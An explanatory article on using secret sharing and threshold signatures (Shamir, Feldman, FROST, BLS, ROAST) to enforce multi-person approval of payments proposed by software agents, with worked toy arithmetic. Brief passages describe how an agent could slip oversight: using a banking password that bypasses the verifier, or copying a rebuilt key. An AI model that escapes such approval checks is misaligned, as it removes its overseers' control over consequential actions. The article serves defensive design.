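# Threshold signatures and secret sharing for human oversight of automated decisions

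## What is joint approval of an automated decision, and what does cryptography add?

Joint approval is a rule that a consequential action goes ahead only after several approvers consent. Institutions have long applied such rules to people who release nuclear weapons or move large sums of money. Software agents, programs that carry out tasks in other systems with little supervision, need similar rules because some of them now hold credentials for sending money or deleting data. Two cryptographic techniques can enforce joint approval. Secret sharing divides a secret among several holders so that only authorised groups of them can recover it. A threshold signature is a single digital signature that a large enough group of holders makes together. Either technique can turn "two of these three people must agree" from an instruction into a condition that a computer checks, but neither can show on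 its own that the people who agreed had looked at what they were approving.

Suppose a company's accounts department runs an agent that matches invoices to deliveries. The agent calculates that the company owes a supplier $2.4 million and proposes a wire transfer. Payments of that size need approval from any two of three people: the controller, the treasurer and the compliance officer. The payment system must refuse the transfer until two of them have consented. This is called a k-of-n threshold, here with k = 2 and n = 3. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) uses a transfer of the same amount, also with two required approvals, as a worked example. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and is not itself a standard.

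### One payment, from proposal to execution

The agent is the proposer, and the three officers are the approvers. The approvers here are all people, but a program such as a fraud screen could also be one. A component called the verifier checks the approvals and then allows or refuses the payment, and another, the executor, sends the money. A workflow service usually carries requests from the agent to the officers and brings their answers back.

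The agent first writes a full record of the payment: the kind of action, the amount, the currency, the receiving account and the time of the request. The workflow service computes a short fingerprint of that record, called the action digest, and sends both to the officers. Each officer reads the payment on their own device and either signs or refuses, within fifteen minutes in Schrock's example. The service passes the signatures to the verifier, which recomputes the digest from the payment about to go out, checks each signature against that digest and the key on file for a listed officer, and counts how many different officers signed. The executor sends the money only if two different officers have signed, and then marks the approval as used.

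Requests can also be rejected or go unanswered. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in businesses, approval lets execution continue, rejection terminates it, and a timeout either terminates it or puts it on hold, as the organisation chooses. This separates the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to carry it out. Schrock's *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (2026), a companion draft on approval by several people, requires refusal if the policy is malformed, an approval is unreadable or any check fails.

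The verifier's position matters as much as its logic. Schrock regards a check inside the system that performs the action as strongest, and a check in an intermediate layer as weaker. For example, if the agent also has a banking password that works without the verifier, joint approval restrains the agent only when it uses the supervised route.

### The two-person rule and separation of duties

The payment example combines two older controls. The two-person rule requires two people for the same act. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists it in its catalogue of security controls as "dual authorization", under which two authorised individuals must approve selected commands or actions before they execute. Separation of duties divides different functions among different people. For instance, the staff who administer access rights do not also administer the audit of those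 rights. In the payment example, the first control requires two signatures, and the second keeps the proposer off the list of approvers. Schrock's drafts require both controls and forbid one human to fill two places. These rules are meant to prevent a manipulated agent, or a single corrupt or coerced officer, from moving the money alone. Two corrupt officers can still do so together, which is why NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty. NIST also tells them to weigh the risk of dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response, because finding a second approver takes time.

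### From a button to a signature

Many companies already run something like this without cryptography. The controller clicks "approve" in a workflow tool, and the tool changes a field in its database from "pending" to "approved". Schrock objects that the tool's operator can alter that database. An intruder who has taken over the service can also alter it, as can an agent with more database access than anyone intended. The payment system reads the field and cannot distinguish the controller's click from an administrator's edit.

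A digital signature closes this particular gap, and it takes three ideas to explain how.

A **hash function** turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Schrock's drafts use SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. The same input always gives the same digest, changing one digit in the amount gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The officers can therefore sign a few dozen characters and still commit themselves to every detail of the payment. Two computers that write the same payment with its fields in a different order will get different digests, so the drafts prescribe one canonical way of writing it.

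A **key pair** consists of two numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares freely. The public key is easy to calculate from the private key, but reversing that calculation is infeasible at realistic key sizes.

The calculation relies on **arithmetic modulo a prime**, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Modulo 17, only the numbers 0 to 16 exist, and every result gives way to its remainder after division by 17:

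- 9 + 12 = 21, which leaves 4.
- 5 − 9 = −4, which becomes 13 after adding 17.
- 5 × 7 = 35, which leaves 1.

The last line makes division possible. Since 5 × 7 gives 1, dividing by 5 means multiplying by 7, so 3 ÷ 5 = 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves 4. (As a check, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 3.) Every number except 0 has such a partner when the modulus is prime. If the modulus were 12, 4 would have no partner, because its multiples leave only 0, 4 or 8.

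Wrapping round can also hide a number. If we add a number drawn at random from 0 to 16 to 11, modulo 17, each of the seventeen possible results is equally likely, so someone who learns only the result learns nothing about the 11. Wrapping round also makes some calculations hard to reverse. The successive powers of 3 modulo 17 are 3, 9, 10, 13, 5, 15, 11, with no obvious pattern. A toy private key of 7 would therefore give the public key 11, the seventh number in that list. Anyone can recover this private key by trying the sixteen possible exponents. With a suitable prime of about six hundred digits, no published method would find the exponent in a useful time on existing computers.

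A **digital signature** is a number that the owner of a private key computes from that key and a digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the digest and the key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check, and a signature on one digest fails the check for any other digest.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a login scheme for AI agents that uses both a flag and a signature to record human approval. Each request from an agent carries a flag that, when set, means "a human approved this specific action". The request must then also carry the approver's signature over the hash of the request. An attacker who controls the agent's software can set the flag but cannot produce the signature as long as the key stays on the approver's device.

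That condition matters because a workflow service that stores the officers' private keys and signs for them after a click adds almost no protection over the database field. Whoever controls the service can sign too. Schrock therefore requires keys that the operator does not possess. The verifier's list of public keys needs the same protection, since someone who can add their own key under the treasurer's name can approve decisions as the treasurer without forging a signature. Cryptography reduces what the company has to trust to the approvers' devices, the list of keys and the verifier.

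### Three ways to enforce "k of n"

One signature shows that one key was used. A rule that requires several approvers needs something more, and the three common constructions differ in where they enforce the required number of approvers.

| | Separate signatures | A secret rebuilt from shares | A threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What reaches the payment system** | Two signatures from two keys | The secret, or something made with it | One ordinary signature |
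| **What enforces "2 of 3"** | The verifier's code and its list of keys | The mathematics of the shares, until someone rebuilds the secret | The mathematics of the shares, at every signature |
| **What each use exposes** | Which approvers signed, but no secret | The whole secret, to the machine that combines the shares | Neither key nor shares, and usually not who signed |

With separate signatures, each officer has an ordinary key pair, and the verifier does the counting. Most of the care goes into counting people and not signatures. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a proposal for signed records of human decisions about halted AI agents, counts each person at most once and rejects duplicate entries. Schrock's quorum draft also compares the keys themselves, because one device enrolled under two names would otherwise pass as two people. The two designs part ways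 over stray errors. The first accepts a decision as soon as k entries pass. In the second, one invalid signature sinks the whole set, and the workflow service has to screen out bad ones on arrival so that a garbled third approval does not block a payment that two officers have properly signed. (Names are a hazard in this literature: *Identity-Bound Governance* calls its construction "threshold signing", although it consists of separate signatures.)

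The weakness of separate signatures is that the required number is a setting, so an administrator who can change it from 2 to 1 can abolish the joint approval rule without using or changing any key.

A secret rebuilt from shares removes that setting. Suppose the bank obeys any instruction signed with one company key. The company divides the key into three shares, by a method such as Shamir's scheme, so that any two recover it and one alone reveals nothing about it. No administrator can lower the number by editing a file. But to sign the first payment, two officers enter their shares into a machine that assembles the key. Whoever controls that machine can keep a copy and sign every later payment alone, so the two-officer rule is guaranteed only for the first payment. The shares also aren't tied to any particular payment. Schrock points out that rebuilding a secret proves only that somebody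 combined enough shares, and he forbids implementers to present it as approval by several people.

A threshold signature keeps the company key divided even while it is in use. Each participating officer's device uses its share to compute a partial signature on the digest of this one payment, and a signing protocol combines the partial signatures into a single signature that the bank checks against a single public key. NIST (2025) defines a threshold scheme as a cryptographic operation that several parties run jointly while the key is shared among them. They do this "without ever reconstructing the keys", as the ICMC conference abstract *Threshold Cryptography* puts it. The bank need not know that a group exists, which is an advantage where nobody can alter the verifier. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds the signing key on a public blockchain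 effectively controls the assets, and that custodians have turned to threshold and multi-party signing so that stealing one key is not enough to take them.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for authorising the missions of robots controlled by language models, compares threshold signatures with separate ones. With separate signatures, the verifier runs one check per approver. A threshold signature can be a single compact object, but it needs a distributed signing protocol and further assumptions about its setup. According to the paper, waiting for supervisors to answer may take longer than all the computing, so speed of checking is a poor reason to choose a threshold signature when two officers approve one payment. Reference material is also still being developed. NIST has published a call for threshold schemes and is inviting submissions. Separate signatures look like the simpler choice where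 a company can program its own verifier and wants a record of who approved.

### Approving an action and unlocking a resource

NIST uses the phrase "dual authorization" for two different things. The control in its catalogue covers the approval of commands and actions. Its glossary entry, *dual authorization*, describes a system of storage and handling that prevents any one person from accessing certain resources alone.

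If two officers unlock the payment account, the agent can send $2.4 million to the supplier, or $24 million to someone else, until somebody locks it again. If they instead sign the digest of the payment, they approve only that payment. Rebuilding a secret to unlock something suits cases where people need to control access itself, such as recovering a backup key or opening a sealed archive, but it is a poor fit for the payment.

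A threshold signature does not always mean that the signers approved a specific decision, however. Officers who jointly sign the statement "the agent may use this account until Friday" produce a valid signature, but they have only unlocked a resource. *Agent Authenticator* allows standing permissions of this sort but limits them by having the human sign a mandate that names the permitted actions, an expiry date and the actions that still need fresh approval. NIST's glossary entry also requires each of the two people to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A verifier that counts two signatures cannot test whether the treasurer would have recognised a wrong account number.

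## How does secret sharing divide a key among several people?

Suppose the company also has a single recovery key that opens an encrypted backup of its payment records. If one officer keeps the key, that officer can lose it or open the backup in secret. If five officers each keep a copy, the company is unlikely to lose the key, but any of the five can use it alone.

Two officers can split the key using a random number. One keeps the random number, and the other keeps the sum of the key and the random number, modulo a prime. Neither knows anything about the key until they subtract one number from the other. But if either officer loses a number, nobody can open the backup again. The company would prefer that any three of the five officers could recover the key and any two would learn nothing about it.

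Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) showed how to divide a key among any number of holders, n, so that any k of them can recover it. The paper starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With padlocks, every group of five scientists needs a lock that only the other six can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys. In Shamir's scheme, each scientist carries one number, no longer than the secret.

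### Points on a curve

It takes two points to determine a straight line, since infinitely many lines pass through any single point. Three points determine a curve of the form a + bx + cx². In general, k points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial whose highest power of x is at most k − 1. Shamir's scheme makes the secret the value of such a polynomial at x = 0 and gives the holders its values at other points.

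The person or machine that divides the secret is called the dealer. The dealer picks a prime p larger than both the secret s and the number of holders, and writes down

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo p).

The dealer draws the coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ at random from 0 to p − 1. Holder number i receives the share f(i). Nobody can be holder number 0, because f(0) is the secret.

For a toy version of the company's 3-of-5 rule, let the prime be 17 and the secret 5, and suppose the dealer draws 3 and 2 as the random coefficients. Then f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x², and the five officers receive these shares:

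| Holder | Calculation | Share modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 + 9 + 18 = 32 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 + 12 + 32 = 49 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 + 15 + 50 = 70 | 2 |

Holders 3 and 4 happen to have the same number, which does no harm. A share is only useful together with its holder's position, and those positions are public.

### Recovering the secret

Three officers could recover the secret by solving for the whole polynomial, but they only need its value at 0. A formula named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange gives that value directly as a weighted sum of their shares:

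f(0) = the sum of λᵢ × f(i) over every holder i who takes part,

where λᵢ = the product of j ÷ (j − i) over every other participating holder j.

The weights λᵢ are the Lagrange coefficients. When holders 1, 2 and 3 take part, they are:

- λ₁ = 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
- λ₂ = 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- λ₃ = 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

The sum is therefore 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 1 × 15 = 30 − 6 + 15 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17.

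The coefficients depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can calculate them without knowing the shares. A different group uses different coefficients but gets the same answer. For holders 1, 4 and 5, the first coefficient is 4/3 × 5/4 = 5/3. Modulo 17, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 6, so 5/3 becomes 5 × 6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13. The coefficients for holders 4 and 5 are 4 and 1. The sum is then 13 × 10 + 4 × 15 + 1 × 2 = 192, which again leaves a remainder of 5.

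### Why two shares reveal nothing

Now suppose that holders 1 and 2 conspire. They know their own shares, 10 and 2, and can calculate the coefficients that they would use if holder 3 joined them. So they know that

secret = 3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + f(3) = 24 + f(3), or 7 + f(3) modulo 17.

If holder 3's share is 0, the secret is 7. If it is 1, the secret is 8, and if it is 10, the secret wraps round to 0. Each of the seventeen possible shares gives a different secret, so the conspirators cannot rule out any number from 0 to 16.

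Their two shares also do not make any of those numbers more likely. The dealer drew the two random coefficients from 17 × 17 = 289 equally likely pairs, and for each candidate secret, exactly one pair would have given holder 1 a 10 and holder 2 a 2. Any outside reason the conspirators had to suspect that the secret was 5 is just as strong after they compare shares. Shamir makes the same argument for any k − 1 shares and any suitable prime.

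Cryptographers call this information-theoretic secrecy, or perfect secrecy. The two shares do not contain the missing information, so even unlimited computing power could not extract it. A private key has weaker protection, because an attacker with unlimited time could compute it from the public key.

Small programming mistakes can destroy perfect secrecy. If the program used ordinary arithmetic instead of arithmetic modulo 17, holder 2's share would be 19, and holder 2 would know that the secret was odd because 2a₁ + 4a₂ is always even. A programmer might also require the coefficient of x² to be nonzero, so that the curve bends. Holders 1 and 2 could then rule out 1 as the secret, because the only polynomial that fits it and their shares is the straight line 1 + 9x. With a prime as small as 17, anybody has a one in seventeen chance of guessing the secret, which is why real systems often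 use primes of around 256 bits.

Shamir recommends setting n = 2k − 1 for storing keys, as the 3-of-5 rule does. The company can then lose two shares and still open its backup, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing. George Blakley independently published a geometric scheme in the same year. Each holder receives a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions), and the secret is a coordinate of the point where k of them meet. Shamir describes Blakley's scheme as somewhat less efficient than his own.

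### False shares and dishonest dealers

Shamir's scheme keeps the secret from groups that are too small, but it does not check that each share is genuine. Suppose holder 3 submits 16 instead of 15. The sum becomes 30 − 6 + 16 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 6, so holders 1 and 2 get the wrong key. Holder 3 can calculate the right key from their shares and the real third share.

Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, notes that the dealer could prevent this by authenticating every share, for example with a signature. But a dishonest dealer can also authenticate false shares. If the dealer gives holder 5 a 3 instead of a 2, holders 1, 2 and 3 will recover 5, while holders 1, 4 and 5 will recover 6. The company may not find out until it needs the backup and the three officers who try to recover the key include holder 5.

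Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share when it arrives. Earlier methods needed a back-and-forth exchange between the dealer and the holders. In Feldman's method, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial once, and the holders use these commitments to check their shares themselves. Each commitment is a number that fixes a coefficient without stating it openly.

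To make a commitment, the dealer raises a public number to the power of the coefficient, modulo a second and larger prime. For the toy example we can use powers of 8 modulo 103. They repeat after exactly seventeen steps, so the exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer publishes:

- 8⁵ = 14, for the secret 5
- 8³ = 100, for the coefficient 3
- 8² = 64, for the coefficient 2

Holder i raises 8 to the power of their share and compares the result with 14 × 100ⁱ × 64 to the power i². Multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, so the second expression equals 8 to the power 5 + 3i + 2i², the value a genuine share must give. For holder 3, both 8¹⁵ and 14 × 100³ × 64⁹ leave a remainder of 66. A false share of 16 would leave 13 and fail. The officers can run the same test on each other's shares when they recover the key.

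The test works only if all the holders see the same commitments. A dealer who sent each holder a different list of commitments could give them shares from different curves and still pass every holder's check. In *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (Chen and Lindell, 2024), the holders send one another the list they received, and a holder stops if the lists differ.

Publishing commitments also means that the secrecy is no longer information-theoretic. As with the toy private key earlier, anyone can find the toy secret by trying every exponent. Primes of realistic size prevent this for a randomly chosen key, but a four-digit safe combination could still be found in at most ten thousand tries. Feldman therefore shares a large random number and hides the real secret in a part of it that nobody can feasibly predict from the commitment. Chen and Lindell argue that the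 problem disappears when the secret is a private signing key, because the first commitment is then the public key. The officers can compare it with the public key the bank has on file to confirm that they hold shares of the right key.

### Creating a key without a dealer

Feldman's checks can show that the dealer divided the key properly, but the dealer still knows the whole key and could keep a copy. Distributed key generation removes this risk by having several holders act as dealers to one another. Each contributes a random number. The key is the sum of these numbers, and nobody ever calculates that sum.

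Chen and Lindell point out that k contributors are enough, since any k holders could rebuild the key anyway. In the toy example, holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore create the key while holders 4 and 5 only receive shares:

1. The three contributors each draw a random polynomial and keep it secret. Suppose they draw 4 + x + 6x², 12 + 8x + 3x² and 6 + 11x + 10x².
2. They each prepare commitments to their own coefficients, as Feldman's dealer does, and first send them in sealed form, such as a hash that includes some random data. They reveal the commitments only when all the sealed versions have arrived. They also prove that they know the coefficients behind the commitments, without disclosing them.
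3. They each send every holder the value of their polynomial at that holder's position. Holder 4 receives 2, 7 and 6.
4. Every holder checks these values against the commitments and stops if one of them fails.
5. Every holder adds up the values they received. Holder 4's share is 2 + 7 + 6 = 15.
6. Anyone can multiply the first commitments from the three lists to get the public key. Here 79 × 81 × 9 leaves 14 modulo 103.

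The three polynomials add up to 5 + 3x + 2x², so the officers hold the same shares a dealer would have given them. The key is 5, the remainder when 4 + 12 + 6 = 22 is divided by 17, but no person or machine has had to combine those three numbers.

The sealing in step 2 prevents the last contributor from choosing a polynomial after seeing everyone else's commitments. Otherwise that person could try many polynomials and publish one that gave the joint public key a property they wanted. Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that Torben Pedersen's earlier protocol, which allows this bias, is still good enough for a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature.

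When the holders are people with their own devices, getting them all online at once can be harder than the mathematics. Chen and Lindell therefore limit their protocol to two rounds of messages. Each contributor connects once per round, and they don't have to connect at the same time. One uncooperative contributor can halt the process, but that seems tolerable for something a company does rarely and can restart.

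Joint signing does not always include distributed key generation, however. The Crypto Forum Research Group's specification, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, leaves key generation out of scope and describes only the version with a trusted dealer, in an appendix. A company that follows the appendix has to trust that the dealer's machine kept no copy of the key. Anyone assessing a claim that "no one person can sign" therefore needs to know how the company created the key.

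### What a rebuilt key allows

Even a key that was created as separate shares loses its protection when the holders rebuild it. Whoever controls the machine that combines the shares can keep a copy of the key and use it for anything, as often as they like.

Shamir's own example has this problem. He describes a company whose executives carry shares of its signing key on magnetic cards. Any three of them can insert their cards into a device, which makes a temporary copy of the key, signs a cheque and later destroys the copy. Shamir observes that the device needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret information. This is true between cheques, but during signing the device contains the whole key. The executives cannot tell from the finished cheque whether the device has destroyed its copy. They also have to trust it to sign the right cheque.

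Giving the officers new shares afterwards would not help, because a thief who has the key doesn't need any shares. The company would have to replace the key itself.

The risk depends on how often the company needs the key. If it restores a backup once every two years, the three officers can meet around an offline computer, open the backup and wipe the machine. They can then encrypt the backup under a new key and divide that one. But if an agent proposes forty payments a day, the officers would have to rebuild the signing key forty times a day, giving a thief a chance to copy it each time. If the agent had access to the machine, it could copy the key too.

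Secret sharing therefore suits keys that people rarely need, such as recovery keys for backups and encrypted files. To approve many separate actions, the officers need a way to sign without ever assembling the key.

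## How can a group sign without any one of them holding the key?

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recovered the toy key 5 as a weighted sum of their shares, 10, 2 and 15. To sign a payment without assembling the key, they need a signing formula that can be split the same way. If the formula only multiplies the key by a public number and adds something to it, each holder can apply it to their own share, and the results add up to the signature that the whole key would produce. Schnorr signatures use such a formula.

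### A signature that splits into a sum

The owner of an ordinary Schnorr key has a private key x and a public key X = gˣ, where g is a public number. To sign a message, the owner's device does three things:

1. It draws a secret random number r, called the signing nonce, and calculates R = gʳ.
2. It hashes R, X and the message into a number c, called the challenge.
3. It calculates s = r + c·x.

The signature consists of R and s. A verifier recalculates c and checks that gˢ equals R × Xᶜ, which holds because multiplying powers of g adds their exponents.

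As before, g is 8, the private key is 5 and the public key is 14. Exponents are taken modulo 17 and everything else modulo 103. If r is 6, then R = 8⁶ = 9. If the hash gives a challenge of 4, then s = 6 + 4 × 5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17. The verifier computes 8⁹ and 9 × 14⁴ and gets 76 for both.

The nonce r hides the key x. Anyone who learned r could subtract it from s and divide by c to get x. Using the same r for two different messages also reveals x.

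Now divide the key. Since x is the sum of the weighted shares λᵢ·xᵢ, c·x is the sum of λᵢ·c·xᵢ. With the challenge 4, the officers' contributions are:

- Holder 1: 3 × 4 × 10 = 120, which leaves 1.
- Holder 2: −3 × 4 × 2 = −24, which leaves 10.
- Holder 3: 1 × 4 × 15 = 60, which leaves 9.

They add up to 20, which leaves 3, and so does 4 × 5.

Sending these numbers directly would reveal the officers' shares. Everybody knows that holder 1 multiplied their share by 12, so anyone who sees the result, 1, can divide it by 12 to get the share, 10. Each officer therefore adds their own secret nonce, rᵢ, and sends rᵢ + λᵢ·c·xᵢ. The nonces add up to a joint nonce r that nobody knows.

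### FROST, step by step

This simple version allows a forgery when the officers sign several payments at once. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, prevents this by giving every signer two nonces instead of one. The Crypto Forum Research Group published its specification of FROST in 2024. A coordinator, such as the company's workflow service, passes messages between the signers. It needs only public information and holds no share of the key.

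In round one, each signer's device draws two secret nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ. This step doesn't depend on the payment, so the device can do it before the officer sees the payment.

**Round two.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each device checks that its own commitments are on the list and then calculates four things:

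- the binding factor ρᵢ, by hashing the group's public key, the message, the full list of commitments and the signer's number
- the joint commitment R, by raising each Eᵢ to the power ρᵢ, multiplying it by Dᵢ and multiplying the results for all signers together
- the challenge c, by hashing R, the public key and the message
- the partial signature zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·c·xᵢ

The device sends zᵢ to the coordinator and deletes both nonces.

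**Aggregation.** The coordinator adds up the partial signatures to get s, checks the finished signature and publishes it.

Suppose the hashes give the binding factors 3, 14 and 11 and the challenge 4:

| Holder | Nonces d, e | Commitments D, E | Binding factor ρ | d + ρ·e | λ·c·x | Partial signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7 | 64, 72 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 61, 79 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 6 |
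| 3 | 1, 10 | 8, 93 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The partial signatures add up to 14, and the joint commitment R is 23. The bank checks that 8¹⁴ and 23 × 14⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 103. Both leave 34, so it accepts the signature. The bank would use the same check for a single signer.

The specification defines five combinations of mathematical group and hash function. Two of them produce signatures that existing software for the widely used Ed25519 and Ed448 schemes accepts. An ordinary Ed25519 signer derives the nonce from the key and the message, so the same message always gets the same signature. FROST signers must not do this, because a dishonest co-signer could restart the session with different commitments and get a second response that uses the same nonce with a new challenge. CFRG warns that this allows complete recovery of the key. FROST signers instead derive each nonce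 by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with their share, which also gives some protection if a device's random number generator is poor.

The coordinator chooses the message in round two. The specification leaves it to the application to check whether the signers should sign it, so the company has to ensure that each officer's device displays the payment and waits for a decision before calculating zᵢ.

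### Why every signer needs two nonces

Suppose the officers use the simple version, with one nonce each. Holders 2 and 3 are dishonest, and holder 1 is willing to sign harmless payments. The dishonest pair open two sessions at the same time, and holder 1's device commits to a nonce in each, r and r′. The pair choose their own commitments last, and because the challenge is a hash that covers everyone's commitments, they can try different commitments until they get the challenges they want, say 3 in one session and 8 in the other. Holder 1 approves both payments and sends r + λ₁·3·x₁ for the first and r′ + λ₁·8·x₁ for the second.

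These add up to (r + r′) + λ₁·11·x₁, which is what holder 1 would have sent for a payment with the nonce r + r′ and the challenge 11. If the pair have arranged for a fraudulent payment to have that challenge, they can add their own contributions and produce a valid signature on it, even though holder 1 never saw it.

With numbers of realistic size, the pair could not make two challenges add up to a third, but every extra open session gives them more challenges to combine. Manu Drijvers and colleagues described attacks of this kind in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019). *On the (in)Security of ROS* (2021), by Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues, then gave a fast method that works once the attacker has about as many open sessions as the key has bits, typically 256. Three officers would rarely have 256 approvals under way at once, but a program that serves as an approver could.

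In FROST, holder 1's effective nonce is d₁ + ρ₁·e₁, where ρ₁ depends on the message and everyone's commitments. Whenever the dishonest pair change a commitment to steer one challenge, holder 1's effective nonce and the fraudulent payment's challenge also change. The pair can no longer keep one side of the equation fixed while they adjust the other.

### Signing in a single round with BLS

BLS signatures, named after Dan Boneh, Ben Lynn and Hovav Shacham, have no nonce, so signers can skip the first round. The signer turns the message into a group element h, and the signature is hˣ. In the threshold version, each holder sends h raised to the power of their share. Anyone can raise each of these to the power λᵢ and multiply the results to get hˣ.

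If h is 72, the three officers send 72¹⁰ = 64, 72² = 34 and 72¹⁵ = 100, all modulo 103. Combining them gives 64³ × 34⁻³ × 100 = 8, the same value as 72⁵.

BLS suits busy people because the coefficients are applied only at the end, so no officer needs to know who else will sign. The treasurer can approve at nine and the controller at noon, and if a third officer never answers, somebody else's partial signature can be used instead. The drawback is that the verifier needs special elliptic curves and a function called a pairing to check that the signature and the public key contain the same exponent. NIST does not specify BLS, so a company needs to confirm that its bank or its hardware supports it.

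### Why RSA and ECDSA need other techniques

An RSA signature, like a BLS signature, is a message hash raised to a secret power, but RSA is harder to split among signers because the Lagrange coefficients involve division. RSA exponents wrap round at a number that must stay secret, since anyone who knows it can calculate the private key. The signers therefore cannot turn 5/3 into a whole number, as the officers did modulo 17. Victor Shoup's *Practical Threshold Signatures* (2000) avoids the division by multiplying every coefficient by n!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. For five holders, n! is 120, so 5/3 becomes 200. The signers then obtain the signature raised to a known power, and a standard calculation with the public exponent recovers the signature. They need only one round, although Shoup relied on a trusted dealer to create the key.

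ECDSA, the scheme behind most Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions, calculates s = (h + q·x) ÷ u, where h is the message digest, x is the private key, u is the secret nonce and q is a public number derived from the nonce. Signers who each hold part of u cannot invert their parts separately and add the results. If two signers hold 2 and 3, then 1/(2 + 3) is 7 modulo 17, but 1/2 + 1/3 is 15. Multiplying by the shared key also creates terms that combine one signer's part of the nonce with another's part of the key. In most protocols, each pair of signers therefore runs a smaller protocol that converts such a product into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Each signer gets one of the numbers, and neither learns the other's secret. These protocols use either encryption that permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers or a technique called oblivious transfer, and signers may also have to prove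 that they followed the rules. Despite this complexity, *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes threshold ECDSA as the production baseline for companies that hold digital assets for others.

### When a signer drops out or sends a bad contribution

If holder 3's phone loses its connection during round two of FROST, the partial signatures from holders 1 and 2 are useless. Their coefficients, binding factors and challenge were all calculated for a group that includes holder 3, so the coordinator has to start again with a different group.

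A signer can also ruin the signature by sending a wrong value. If holder 2 sends 7 instead of 6, the total becomes 15 and the finished signature fails. The coordinator can identify who sent the wrong value because it knows g raised to the power of each holder's share, which for holder 2 is 64. It combines that number with holder 2's commitments and the challenge to calculate that g raised to the power of the correct partial signature is 9, whereas the 7 that holder 2 sent gives 8⁷, which is 72. CFRG suggests excluding such a signer from later sessions and leaves the application to detect signers who never answer.

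Signers who don't respond are a harder problem, because the coordinator cannot tell whether they are dishonest or just slow. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it could try all ten possible groups of signers, but a 67-of-100 rule allows more than 10²⁶ groups, which is too many to try.

Tim Ruffing, Viktoria Ronge and colleagues solved this in *ROAST* (2022). The coordinator keeps a list of signers who have answered every request so far. As soon as the list contains k signers, the coordinator removes them and opens a session with them. Signers who return a valid partial signature, along with their commitments for the next session, go back on the list. Those who don't answer stay off the list, and those who send an invalid partial signature stay off for good. Every failed session therefore keeps at least one bad signer off the list. With n − k bad signers, at most n − k sessions can fail before one succeeds,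 so signing takes at most three sessions for 3-of-5 and 34 for 67-of-100. In the paper's experiments, a 67-of-100 group still signed within a few seconds while 33 signers tried to block it. The sessions overlap, so ROAST needs a signing protocol that is safe when many run at once, such as FROST.

ROAST's coordinator treats an officer who rejects a payment like one whose phone is off, and continues with the others. This is consistent with a k-of-n rule, which gives no single approver a veto. A company that wants one objection to stop a payment must enforce that rule separately.

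### Security proofs and NIST's call

Security proofs for threshold signatures make different assumptions about when the attacker chooses victims. A static attacker must choose them before signing begins, while an adaptive attacker can watch several payments go through and then decide whose phone to hack, which is closer to what a real thief would do.

The earlier proofs for FROST covered only static attackers. In *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (2025), Elizabeth Crites, Jonathan Katz, Chelsea Komlo and colleagues used the same assumptions to prove FROST secure against adaptive attackers who corrupt up to (k − 1)/2 signers. To cover up to k − 1 signers in general, they also had to assume that a newly defined problem about vectors is hard. Crites and Alistair Stewart argued in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (2025) that FROST and several similar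 schemes cannot have a full proof without some such assumption or a change to the design. Neither paper contains a working attack.

For a group of five officers, the gap between static and adaptive attackers hardly matters. Under a 3-of-5 rule, there are only ten possible pairs of corrupt officers, so a static attacker who guesses the pair at the start is right one time in ten. An adaptive attacker's chance of success is therefore at most about ten times the static attacker's, which was already negligible. A group of a hundred has so many possible combinations of corrupt officers that this argument no longer gives a useful bound.

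NIST draws a similar line in its *First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, published in final form in January 2026. It requires submitters to prove security against signers who actively break the rules, but asks only for a technical argument about adaptive attackers. Submitters must also supply a specification, open-source code, performance measurements and notes on patents. Their schemes must produce signatures that ordinary verifiers accept.

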